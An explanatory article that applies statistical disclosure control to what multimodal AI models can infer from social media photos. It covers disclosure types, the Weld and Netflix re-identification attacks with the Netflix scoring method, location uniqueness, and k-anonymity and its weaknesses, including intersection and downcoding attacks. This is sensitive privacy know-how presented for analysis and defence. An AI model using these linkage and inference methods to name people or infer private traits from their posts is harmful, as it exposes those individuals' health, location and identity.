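# Statistical disclosure control as a model for what AI can infer from social media photos

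## What counts as disclosure, in a table and in a photograph

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods data publishers use to limit what outsiders can learn about individuals from released data. National statistical offices developed it because they must give the public detailed figures while keeping each respondent's answers confidential. Public concern about official data collection goes back to the 1960s. The Netherlands, where many people objected, held its last traditional census in 1971, as Shlomo (2021) recounts in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*.

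A related problem now arises with social media photos, which no statistical office released. Multimodal models, AI models that take both images and text, can guess a poster's job, home town or health from an ordinary photo and its caption. Statisticians already have exact terms for what an outsider learns from statistical data. Those terms were developed for tables, where they are easiest to learn.

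### The parties and the file

Skinner's *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data* describes three parties. The respondent provides the data. The agency collects it, releases statistical outputs and designs the protection. The intruder, a hypothetical figure the agency imagines in order to judge a release, has access to those outputs and tries to learn something about the respondent from them. Skinner adds a fourth party, the user, for whom the data exist. Protection usually reduces the detail or accuracy of what the user gets, and under most definitions of risk, an agency can eliminate the risk only by releasing nothing.

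Microdata are data with one record per person. Here is an invented file of five.

| Name | Birth year | Sex | District | Occupation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Holm | 1984 | F | Northgate | Nurse | Insomnia |
| Beth Crane | 1984 | F | Northgate | Nurse | Insomnia |
| Carl Dunn | 1961 | M | Northgate | Bus driver | Diabetes |
| Dina Wolfe | 1990 | F | Southgate | Teacher | None |
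| Evan Marsh | 1990 | M | Southgate | Teacher | Asthma |

The name is a direct identifier, a value that identifies a person by itself. An agency deletes that column before release. According to *Measuring Risk*, a chapter of an online practice guide for data publishers, this is always the first step but often not enough. Birth year, sex, district and occupation are quasi-identifiers, which don't identify anyone alone but can in combination. Only one record belongs to a male bus driver born in 1961, so a neighbour who knows these facts about Carl Dunn can find his row even with the names removed. The diagnosis is a sensitive attribute, a fact the intruder wants and the person may want to keep private.

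This sorting of columns depends on what the person looking already knows. *Measuring Risk* warns that any variable in a file could serve as a quasi-identifier. A pharmacist who knows about Carl's diabetes could use the diagnosis to find his row and then read off his occupation. Agencies therefore write down a disclosure scenario before they measure anything. *Microdata*, a chapter of the handbook that several European statistical institutes maintain together, defines this as realistic assumptions about what an intruder might know about respondents and what information the intruder could match against the file. Computer scientists who work on privacy have mostly given up the sorting. Shlomo observes that their literature does not distinguish between identifying and sensitive variables.

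### Three kinds of disclosure

Identity disclosure, also called re-identification, occurs in Skinner's words "if the intruder linked a known individual" to a record or another element of the output. Carl Dunn's neighbour has done this. Agencies fear it in microdata because records are usually so detailed that whoever identifies one automatically learns further facts from it. The chapter *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* makes this point in *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's manual for American agencies.

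Attribute disclosure occurs, in Skinner's words, if the intruder "could determine the value of some survey variable for an identified individual". The match discloses Carl's diabetes in this way, but attribute disclosure can also happen without a match. Suppose a colleague knows that Ada Holm is a nurse, born in 1984, living in Northgate, and that she took part in the survey. Two rows fit, and both list insomnia, so the colleague learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. *Measuring Risk* gives a starker example, a hospital whose published data show that all its female patients aged 56 to 60 have cancer.

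The manuals do not quite agree about such cases. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* treats identifying the person as part of attribute disclosure. The glossary of the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines attribute disclosure as attribution independent of identification. The European definition is more useful here because Ada's colleague has learned something private without finding her row.

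The colleague did need to know that Ada was in the file. Skinner describes a survey table in which 99 of 100 respondents in some group share an attribute. An intruder who knows someone in that group still cannot be 99% sure that the person has the attribute, because the person may not have taken part in the survey. Statisticians call knowledge of who took part "response knowledge", and agencies work to keep it from outsiders. Someone who looks at a photo on a person's own account already has it.

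Inferential disclosure is the loosest of the three. The Federal Committee takes its definition from Duncan and colleagues, who wrote in 1993 that it occurs when released data let someone determine a characteristic of an individual "more accurately than otherwise would have been possible". Skinner describes a similar concept, prediction disclosure, in which the intruder predicts a value with some uncertainty. Five rows are too few to illustrate inferential disclosure. If the file had 50,000 rows, and 30% of nurses in it had insomnia compared with 10% of everybody else, anyone who knows a nurse could better guess whether that nurse has insomnia, even if the nurse never answered the survey. In the manuals' standard example, the data show that income and the purchase price of a home are highly correlated, so a third party can estimate an owner's income from the price, which is public.

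### The dispute over inference

Most practical guidance leaves out inferential disclosure. Hundepool and colleagues name only identity and attribute disclosure in their introduction. Their glossary includes inferential disclosure but gives two reasons why statistical institutes generally do not worry about it. First, statistical data exist so that users can infer relationships between variables, so an institute that counted inference as disclosure could release nothing. Second, inferences describe aggregate behaviour, so they often predict one person's values poorly. *Measuring Risk* and the American manual give the same two reasons, but the manual makes an exception for unusually close statistical associations, where a regression model could generate predictions about individuals.

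Shlomo (2018), in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, takes nearly the opposite view. She treats inferential disclosure as the general risk, with identity and attribute disclosure as components of it. She considers inferential disclosure the main concern for newer forms of release, such as websites where users build their own census tables. A user might request a table of residents aged 60 and over, then one of residents aged 61 and over, and subtract the second from the first. The difference describes only residents who are exactly 60, who may be very few even though both tables had large counts. Shlomo also notes that a model with very high predictive power can harm a person who is not in the data.

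*The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) calls the split between attribute and inferential disclosure "a false distinction", because every disclosure of either kind involves some error. The European handbook's definition of attribute disclosure partly supports this view, since it includes estimated values.

The firmest defence of inference comes from computer scientists. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that he smokes can conclude that his risk is elevated. The studies did not violate his privacy, because researchers reached the result before he was born. The paper defends the US Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise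 so that the published results barely depend on any one person's record. Critics had shown that they could predict the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from names and addresses as well with the protected data as with the older release. Bun and colleagues argue that the technique was working as intended, since the prediction reflected a pattern in the population and would change if the voter moved house.

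Much of the disagreement over what counts as disclosure is about what to compare the release with. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a release should not let an unauthorised party learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. By that standard, the smoking studies do disclose something about Mr. S. According to Shlomo's 2021 paper, Dwork and Naor later showed that nobody can prevent breaches under this definition. They proposed comparing the release with one made from the same database minus a single person's record, and by that standard the studies disclose nothing about Mr. S.

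Inferential disclosure has to stay on the list of disclosure types for photographs. The institutes' first reason for setting it aside was that data are released so that people can study relationships between variables, but hardly anyone posts a picture of a kitchen for that purpose. Researchers can test the second reason, that inferences fit individuals badly, on photos as well as on surveys. In the argument about Mr. S, the general rule came from medical research, but somebody still had to find out that he smokes, and a photo of a cigarette packet on his table could reveal that.

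### What the model takes in and gives out

A multimodal model receives one or more images along with text, such as a caption and a question, and produces text. Software converts the images and words into numerical vectors, which the model processes together, using patterns from its training to write an answer piece by piece. Asked about a photo of a kitchen, it can transcribe lettering, name objects and offer an opinion on who lives there. It can also set out that opinion as a form with entries for age, occupation and town. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), the paper behind the PRISM benchmark, examines a model's ability to combine clues from several harmless-looking photos and posts. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) sets a broader task, in which an intruder derives a private profile of a user from all of that user's public posts and may also use text recognition, web search and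 map search. Search makes a large difference because it lets the intruder compare the posts with a second source, when the model would otherwise have only the posts and what it learned in training.

### A photograph of a kitchen

In an invented example, someone posts a photo of their kitchen with the caption "finally off nights". A carrier bag from a supermarket chain that operates in only one region is on the counter, a lanyard printed with a hospital's name hangs from a door handle, and a school's calendar is stuck to the fridge. The poster meant to communicate the caption, while the bag, the lanyard and the calendar are incidental details, which are things visible in a photo that the poster did not mean to communicate.

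| In the post | What anyone can see or read | What an outsider must infer | How the inference could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Somebody is "off nights" | The poster worked night shifts and has moved to days | The poster is a parent whose baby now sleeps through |
| Bag | The name of a regional chain | The poster lives in that region | A visiting relative left it |
| Lanyard | The name of a hospital | The poster works there, perhaps as a nurse | It belongs to a partner, or the job is in the car park office |
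| Calendar | The name of a school | The poster has a child there, and is probably aged 30 to 50 | The poster teaches there |

Each entry in the second column describes an object or a sentence, and inferring an attribute of the poster from it is a guess. Some of these guesses are good, and they support each other. A night worker with a hospital lanyard is more likely to be on the clinical staff than either clue alone would suggest. The survey file required no such guess. Ada Holm's row has "nurse" under occupation because she, or someone in her household, wrote it on a form.

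All three kinds of disclosure can happen here. If the account is pseudonymous and a colleague from the ward realises whose kitchen this is, that is identity disclosure. If the account carries the poster's real name, the intruder already knows who the poster is but can still learn new facts, such as which school the child attends, which is attribute disclosure. An estimate that the poster sleeps badly after years of night shifts would be inferential disclosure if it is more accurate than a guess made without the photo. In all these cases, the poster is both respondent and publisher, with no agency between them and the intruder.

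To treat such a post as though it were a row of microdata is to commit oneself to five claims.

1. An outsider can turn a photo into attribute values. The lanyard has to become "occupation: hospital staff" reliably enough to fill a cell in a table.
2. A few such values single out one person. Many people in the region work at the hospital, and fewer of them also have a child at that school and have just come off nights.
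3. Some named source holds the same values. To get from "one person fits" to a name, the intruder needs auxiliary information, meaning whatever the intruder knows from outside the data in question. A staff directory might serve, or a parents' association page, or a colleague's memory.
4. The visible values predict hidden ones better than population figures do. The test is the imputation baseline: how well one could guess the attribute from population statistics, without the photo. If a tenth of all adults have insomnia, a model that answers "no insomnia" for everyone is right nine times in ten and has learned nothing from anybody's kitchen.
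5. So the measures and remedies of disclosure control apply. An analyst could then score a post by k-anonymity, the condition that every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k-1 others, and could protect it by removing or coarsening details, as an agency does with a file.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. An intruder who wants to name a stranger from the photo alone needs the first three to all be true, and the attempt may fail just because a parents' page doesn't list anyone's employer. If the account already shows the poster's name, an intruder who wants to guess at the poster's health needs only legible clues and a real correlation between night work and illness, without uniqueness or a second source.

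## How linkage attacks put names to records

A linkage attack re-identifies people by matching records across two sources that share some values. One source has private facts without names, and the other has names. Suppose a state has released this invented hospital file to researchers:

| Record | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02138 | 4 March 1951 | M | Gout |
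| 2 | 02138 | 9 June 1970 | F | Asthma |
| 3 | 02139 | 22 November 1983 | F | Migraine |

Anyone can buy the local voter list:

| Name | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Avery | 02138 | 4 March 1951 | M |
| Jane Birch | 02138 | 9 June 1970 | F |
| Ruth Cole | 02138 | 9 June 1970 | F |
| Sam Dale | 02139 | 5 May 1962 | M |

The intruder matches the two tables on the columns they share, which are ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. Record 1 matches one voter, Tom Avery, so the intruder links him to the gout. Record 2 matches two voters, Jane Birch and Ruth Cole, and the intruder can only pick one at random. Record 3 matches no one, perhaps because the patient never registered to vote.

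The match on record 1 could be wrong. Suppose Hugh Frost, who isn't on the voter list, has the same birth date and ZIP code as Tom, and Hugh is the one with gout. The join would still produce Tom's name, and the intruder couldn't detect the error from the two tables.

Statisticians therefore distinguish between uniqueness in the sample, uniqueness in the population, and re-identification. Record 1 is unique in the sample because no other record in the released file has its combination of values. It is not unique in the population, because two men in the ZIP code have that combination. Re-identification requires a correct link to a name, which the intruder here doesn't have. The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2015) lists the failure to separate these three concepts among the reasons why research on re-identification has been a poor guide to policy.

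### Governor Weld and the 87%

On 18 May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed on stage at a college graduation. Local television showed the collapse repeatedly, and newspapers reported his hospital, his tests and the diagnosis of influenza. A state insurance commission had given researchers a file of hospital data with the names deleted, and Weld had assured the public that this protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and used it to find his record in the hospital file. Six people on the list shared his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent him his medical record. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) retells the story and disputes it.

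An intruder could find many other people this way. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was likely to be unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Sweeney counts 365 birthdays, a lifetime of 76 years and two sexes, which makes 365 × 76 × 2 = 55,480 possible combinations within each ZIP code. The 1990 census counted 248,418,140 people, and there were 29,343 ZIP codes, so the average ZIP code had about 8,466 residents, or about 0.15 per combination. Most combinations therefore match no one, and those that match anyone usually match only one person. The chance that none of the other 8,465 residents shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/55,480)^8,465, or about 86%.

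This calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over ZIP codes, ages up to 76, days of the year and the two sexes. The assumption about ZIP codes causes the most error, because most people live in large ones. Weld's ZIP code had about 35,000 residents, or 0.63 people per cell. By the same formula, only 53% of them would be alone in their cell.

Sweeney calculated the published 87% from the real number of people in each ZIP code and age band, but applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a band had no more people than cells (combinations of birth date and sex), Sweeney counted everyone in it as likely to be unique, and otherwise nobody. The band from 25 to 34 has 7,300 cells. If a ZIP code had exactly 7,300 residents of that age, Sweeney would count them all as likely to be unique, although scattering them at random would leave only about 37% alone in their cells.

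*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) avoided this problem. Golle counted the people, n, in each group with the same ZIP code, sex and year of birth, and assumed only that births are spread evenly across the year. The expected number who share their birthday with nobody else in the group is then n × (364/365)^(n−1). Added up over the country, these numbers came to 63% of the population in the 2000 census and 61% in 1990. Golle could not explain why these figures were lower than Sweeney's 87%, but suspected the coarser tables of the 1990 census. Sweeney's counting rule looks like a better explanation, and 63% is the better estimate. The result depends heavily on the exact birthday. Golle found that 0.2% of people are unique when the full date of birth is replaced with the year. Coarsening data in this way is one way to reach k-anonymity.

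### Was the Weld match right?

Barth-Jones objects that the voter list had 54,805 names when Cambridge had about 99,000 residents, so another man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could have been missing from it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%, and it would be 66% if there were 150 men in total. On this account, the voter list alone left about one chance in three that the record was somebody else's. Barth-Jones calls the general problem "the myth of the perfect population register". An intruder can be sure of a match only with a complete and accurate list of everyone who might fit, and hardly anybody has one.

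Sweeney could also be confident in the match because much more was public about Weld than about most patients. The press had published his date of admission, tests and diagnosis, which anyone could check against the record. Everyone also knew that he was a state employee who had been in hospital, so an intruder had good reason to expect him in the file.

Barth-Jones is right about the news coverage, but the 62% is too low because it is based on all 174 men, including those the voter list had already ruled out. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If that held for these men, about 61 of them were missing, and the same formula gives about an 85% chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday.

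Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) also re-examined the case in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique, slightly below Barth-Jones's figure, and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second figure is higher because a match can be right even when the person isn't unique. If two men fit, the intruder still picks the right one half the time.

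Sweeney later tried the method on many people at once, using the DNA and health profiles of volunteers in the Personal Genome Project. Sweeney's team reviewed 1,130 profiles, of which 579 included a ZIP code, birth date and sex, and named 241 of those 579 people, fewer than half, as Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. The Personal Genome Project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own project, gives a range of 84% to 97%.

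### The Netflix Prize attack

An agency can identify birth date, sex and ZIP code as risky columns in advance and blur them. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, attacked a file that had no such columns. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million dated film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two acquaintances and compared them with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings in one record and 5 of 229 in the other had changed.

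Each row of such a file has a cell for every film, and nearly all of the cells are blank. Almost every film has been rated by hundreds of subscribers, so a single film is not enough to identify anyone. Combinations of films are much more distinctive. Even when Narayanan and Shmatikov ignored the ratings and dates and compared only which films people had rated, most subscribers had no close match in the file.

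The attack starts from a few films that the intruder believes the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. It gives every record in the file a score:

Score = sum, over the films the intruder knows about, of weight × similarity

Weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

Similarity is highest when the rating and date in the record match what the intruder believes, and it falls as the differences grow. Films with fewer ratings get more weight, so one that 100 subscribers have rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 have rated.

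Some record always gets the highest score, even when the target's record isn't in the file. To guard against a false match in that case, the algorithm subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the result the eccentricity. If it is 1.5 or less, the algorithm reports no match. When the target's record is missing, the wrong records tend to score about equally badly, which keeps the eccentricity low.

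Suppose an intruder thinks a colleague has rated two obscure films, with 100 raters each, and two hits, with 100,000 each. With logarithms to base 10, each obscure film has a weight of 0.5 and each hit has a weight of 0.2. Record A matches on both obscure films and one hit, and scores 1.2. Record B matches on both hits and neither obscure film, and scores 0.4. If the standard deviation is 0.1, A leads by eight standard deviations, even though the intruder was wrong about one film. In an exact join like the one that found Tom Avery, a single wrong value would have excluded the right record.

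Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by taking the intruder's knowledge from the file itself and adding errors. With eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, the attack could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it could single out 68%. Without dates, it worked for 84% of subscribers if the intruder was right about six out of eight films, all outside the 500 most rated. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, the algorithm usually correctly reported no match.

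They also proved why so few facts are enough, using a simpler algorithm that requires every known fact to match. Suppose a wrong record agrees with the target on less than half of the target's entries. The chance that it agrees on m entries picked at random is less than 1 in 2^m. In a file of N records, the chance that any such record matches on all m entries is at most N/2^m. For Netflix's 480,189 records, 26 facts bring this below 1%, and doubling the size of the file would require only one more fact. The experiments needed far fewer than 26 because real records have much less in common than this worst case allows.

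Narayanan and Shmatikov ran a small test with a real second source, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They found two matches, with eccentricities of 28 and 15. For nearly all the other users, the figure was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that wide are unlikely to be coincidence. The test shows that an intruder can get from a public profile to a private record, but the sample was too small and unrepresentative to estimate how many IMDb users are exposed.

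The attack doesn't depend on a fixed list of quasi-identifiers, because anything the intruder knows about a target can serve as an identifier for that target's record. One colleague may have mentioned a horror film at lunch, and another a documentary, so no publisher can work out beforehand which columns to blur. Sweeney later described the Weld case in similar terms, telling Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination found in both a named and an unnamed dataset is enough to link them, whether or not it is demographic. The school calendar in the kitchen photo would be on nobody's list of quasi-identifiers, but it could be decisive for an intruder who knows where the family's children go to school. Netflix's data had standard film titles and dates, whereas clues in posts must first be interpreted, and newer versions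 of the attack use language models to do this.

### Location points and incomplete files

A few known places can single out a person in a dataset, much as a few films can. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records, as Quartz recounts in *Here's why you should stay wary of anonymous data*. The share varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% for four points in phone records from Shenzhen, among people who used their phones often. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* describes a later test on a million people, in which three points singled out 93% and two points 69%.

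These percentages measure uniqueness within a file. To name someone from four points, an intruder also needs the same four points attached to a name, perhaps from dated posts on a public account. Readers often mistake uniqueness for identification. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for example, describes the 95% as the accuracy with which someone could identify users.

De Montjoye's group later studied the card purchases of 1.1 million people. In a letter to *Science*, Barth-Jones and El Emam (2015) objected that purchases that are unique among one bank's customers will often not be unique in the country. The objection applies when the intruder doesn't know whether the target is in the file. An intruder who does know can ignore people outside the file, so uniqueness in the sample is enough. The European handbook's chapter *Microdata* therefore treats records that are unique in the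 sample as relevant when a nosy neighbour knows who took part.

Rocher and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the intruder doesn't know whether a matching record belongs to the target. In their example, an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one that fits an employee, and the insurer replies that it could belong to any of the 99,000 customers whose records weren't published. Many companies and statisticians had relied on that argument, but Rocher and colleagues show that an intruder can calculate how plausible it is. They fit a statistical model to the published sample to estimate how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. They then use the model to estimate p, the probability that a random person has exactly the employee's combination of values. In a population of n people, the chance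 that nobody else has that combination is (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the birthday formula with a better estimate of p.

The model worked well on populations where the researchers knew the answer. When it was trained on 1% of the American census data, only about 5% of the records to which it gave a more than 95% chance of being unique turned out not to be. Extra attributes quickly raise the chance of a correct match. If Weld's record had also listed his five children, that chance would have risen from 77% to 99.8%. The paper's best-known figure is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans, although the analysis behind it covers the population of Massachusetts.

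This refutes the idea that leaving most people out of a release protects those who are in it. But it does not address the problem of Barth-Jones's register, because an intruder can identify a person from fifteen attributes only if they have all fifteen, recorded correctly, next to a name.

### How often real attacks succeed

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, looked for attacks that had actually re-identified people and excluded studies that only estimated the risk. They found fourteen such attacks in about 1,500 articles, including the Weld and Netflix attacks. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of records (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%). For attacks on health data, the average was 34% (95% confidence interval 0% to 74%).

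These averages are too uncertain to be much use, and they combine attacks with different aims. For example, the review counts Weld as one record out of 135,000, although Sweeney was looking only for him and found him. Its more important finding is that only two of the fourteen attacks were on data the publisher had protected according to an existing standard. In one of these, researchers matched British census records against a household survey. The review lists 219 unique matches, but only eight confirmed ones.

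The other was an experiment for the US health department on about 15,000 hospital records, de-identified under the "Safe Harbor" rule that followed the Weld affair. The rule allows only the year of birth and, at most, the first three digits of the ZIP code. The team matched the records against a commercial database, and the hospitals checked the results. Two matches were correct, or 0.013% of the records. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to say whether de-identification works, and advised publishers to keep using it. All four authors did consulting work on de-identification, and a correction to the review (2015) added that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics.

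The computer scientists Narayanan and Felten were much harsher. In *No silver bullet* (2014), they argued that there was no evidence that de-identification works in theory or in practice. Narayanan also called it "silly" to compute probabilities of re-identification from proof-of-concept attacks, in a summary reprinted in Boing Boing's *Big data should not be a faith* (2014). Researchers who only want to show that an attack is possible may try it on a few dozen people, as he and Shmatikov did with IMDb, so their success rate doesn't predict how well a determined intruder would do. For one health dataset, Quartz reported that El Emam put the share of people at risk below 1%, while Narayanan put it above 12%.

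The sceptics have shown that most of the famous attacks were on weakly protected files, and that making dates and places less precise can prevent matching on demographics. But that protection was designed for columns the publisher could foresee an attacker using, and the Netflix attack worked without them. Low match rates may also rise over time. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, point out that nobody can take data back after release, while new datasets to match it against keep appearing. The two correct matches in 15,000 came from one commercial database, as it stood when the team bought access.

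## k-anonymity, its limits, and counting who fits a post

Replacing birth dates with birth years makes matching harder, but a publisher still has to decide how much detail to remove. The best-known rule for this is k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a release as k-anonymous if each person's information in it is indistinguishable from that of at least k − 1 others in the release.

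To state this exactly, take a table and a list of its quasi-identifiers. The equivalence class of a record r, written E(r), is the set of all records, including r, that have the same values as r on every quasi-identifier. The table is k-anonymous if

|E(r)| ≥ k for every record r,

where |E(r)| is the number of records in the class and k is at least 2. An intruder who knows someone's quasi-identifiers then finds at least k rows that fit, and has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right one. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, quotes American education guidance that treats groups of three as the absolute minimum and suggests five or ten for more safety.

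### Making a table 3-anonymous

Here is an invented file from a clinic.

| Name | Age | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 31 | F | 4101 | Diabetes |
| Olga | 34 | F | 4102 | Diabetes |
| Petra | 38 | F | 4101 | Diabetes |
| Quentin | 52 | M | 4103 | Prostate cancer |
| Rosa | 55 | F | 4103 | Depression |
| Sven | 57 | M | 4103 | Prostate cancer |
| Tariq | 62 | M | 4101 | Asthma |
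| Umberto | 64 | M | 4104 | Epilepsy |
| Victor | 69 | M | 4104 | Gout |
| Wilma | 91 | F | 4200 | Dementia |

Age, sex and postcode are the quasi-identifiers. All the ages differ, so every record is the only one in its class even after the clinic deletes the names. The clinic can use generalisation, which replaces a value with a broader one from a fixed series. An exact age becomes a ten-year band and then a wider one, a postcode loses its last digit, and "F" or "M" becomes "any". It can also use suppression, which removes a value or a whole record. Wilma is far from everyone else in both age and postcode, so the clinic would have to generalise other people's records heavily to put them in the same class as hers. It removes her record instead and publishes the rest.

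| Age | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | F | 410x | Diabetes |
| 30–39 | F | 410x | Diabetes |
| 30–39 | F | 410x | Diabetes |
| 50–59 | any | 4103 | Prostate cancer |
| 50–59 | any | 4103 | Depression |
| 50–59 | any | 4103 | Prostate cancer |
| 60–69 | M | 410x | Asthma |
| 60–69 | M | 410x | Epilepsy |
| 60–69 | M | 410x | Gout |

Each class now has three records, so the table is 3-anonymous.

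### What the table still gives away

All three rows in Nadia's class list diabetes, so a colleague who knows her age, her postcode and that she went to the clinic can learn her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers, as Ada Holm's colleague did. k-anonymity places no condition on the sensitive column, so a class of 500 people with the same diagnosis would protect them no better.

The two diagnoses in Rosa's class don't protect her from her neighbour, who knows she is a woman and can rule out prostate cancer, leaving depression. Hiding the sex column for this group, as the clinic did, doesn't prevent this inference by someone who has met her.

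A second file can reveal Umberto's diagnosis, even though his class in the first file contains asthma, epilepsy and gout. Suppose he also visited a hospital across town that published its own file. In that file, the four men aged 60 to 64 have diabetes, epilepsy, migraine and migraine. Anyone who knows that he went to both places can compare the two lists and see that only epilepsy is on both. Both files satisfy k-anonymity, the first with k = 3 and the second with k = 4.

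Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) called this an intersection attack in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, and tested it on two census files. From each file they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With k = 5 in both samples, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first file and about 60% in the second. The second file had 247 possible occupations and the first had 14. With more possible occupations, a person's two groups were less likely to have several in common. Higher values of k made the attack less successful. They assumed that the intruder could always tell which group a person was in, which is true of some anonymisation methods but only roughly true of others.

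Extra columns cause a different problem because fewer patients match on all of them. Suppose the clinic adds three yes-or-no columns (smoker, car owner, lives alone), each splitting its patients evenly. Any three patients have a 1/4 chance of matching on a given column and a 1/64 chance of matching on all three. The clinic would have to blank out most of the new data or form much larger groups.

The online course provider edX dealt with this by treating columns in batches when it released data on 476,532 students taking courses from Harvard and MIT. The team aimed to make the data 5-anonymous on each course's columns separately, and also on the list of courses each student took. Cohen combined the columns and found that 7.1% of students were unique. That figure overstates what an intruder could be sure of, because many students left their gender, birth year or education blank, and a blank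 could stand for any value. Counting each blank as a possible match reduced the figure to 1.9%.

Cohen then picked 135 students whose course certificates, alone or with one demographic detail, made them unique in the file. He searched for them on LinkedIn and put names to three, each of whom had failed to complete a course. An ethics board barred him from contacting them, so the names are unconfirmed, but he estimates with 90–95% confidence that they are right. Three out of 135 is a low yield, especially since he chose students who should have been easy to identify. Still, El Emam and colleagues had objected that nearly all known attacks were on files that nobody had protected to an accepted standard. That objection is weaker here, because statisticians and lawyers had worked to make this file satisfy a federal privacy law.

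### Working backwards from minimal generalisation

Publishers want their data to stay useful, so they try to generalise no more than they must. Cohen calls a method minimal if no value in its output could be more specific without breaking k-anonymity. The clinic's table meets this condition, and a reader who knows that can work out something the clinic meant to hide.

The clinic published the sex of the three patients in their fifties as "any". If all three had been men, it could have printed "M" and still had three matching rows, so at least one must be a woman. Two have prostate cancer, so the woman is the one with depression. The reader can rewrite her row as "50–59, F, 4103, depression", which matches no other row. The reader can do this without a second file or knowing Rosa personally.

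Cohen calls this kind of reversal downcoding. The clinic example depends on the diagnosis column, but he proves that downcoding can succeed even when the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier. With data that fall into clusters, an intruder can narrow at least three-eighths of the columns in a fixed share of the records. With a more contrived dataset, the intruder can almost certainly narrow every value in every record. Cohen chose the data and the generalisation ladders to make the proofs work. They show that k-anonymity doesn't protect every file, but they don't show how many real files are exposed. He knew of no free anonymisation software that guarantees minimal output, and he didn't test the attack on any.

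### l-diversity and t-closeness

l-diversity is a repair for classes like Nadia's. In its simplest form, it requires at least l different sensitive values in each class. The stricter version that Ganta and colleagues tested uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p(s) is the share of a class with sensitive value s, the class must satisfy

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l.

In Nadia's class, one diagnosis has a share of 1, so the left side is 0 and the class reaches only l = 1. Rosa's class has shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so the left side is 0.64, the natural logarithm of 1.9, and the class falls just short of l = 2. Umberto's class, with three equally common diagnoses, reaches l = 3.

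The clinic could pass at l = 2 by merging Nadia's class with Rosa's into a group of six people aged 30 to 59, of whom three have diabetes, two have prostate cancer and one has depression. The left side rises to 1.01, enough for l = 2.7. But Nadia's colleague can still rule out prostate cancer, and three of the four remaining rows list diabetes, so the colleague goes from certain to 75% sure that she has diabetes. Different labels may also mean much the same thing. Ganta and colleagues point out that an intruder who has narrowed a diagnosis to flu, fever or a cold can conclude that the patient has a viral infection.

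t-closeness addresses a further weakness, which is that a class can be diverse and still differ sharply from everyone else. It requires the distribution of sensitive values in each class to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. One simple measure of distance is the share of a class's records that would need a new diagnosis to match the table as a whole. For the merged group this is one third, and for the men in their sixties it is two thirds. If the clinic chose t = 0.4, the men's class would fail. The easiest way to comply would be to put all nine patients into one group, leaving researchers no groups to compare.

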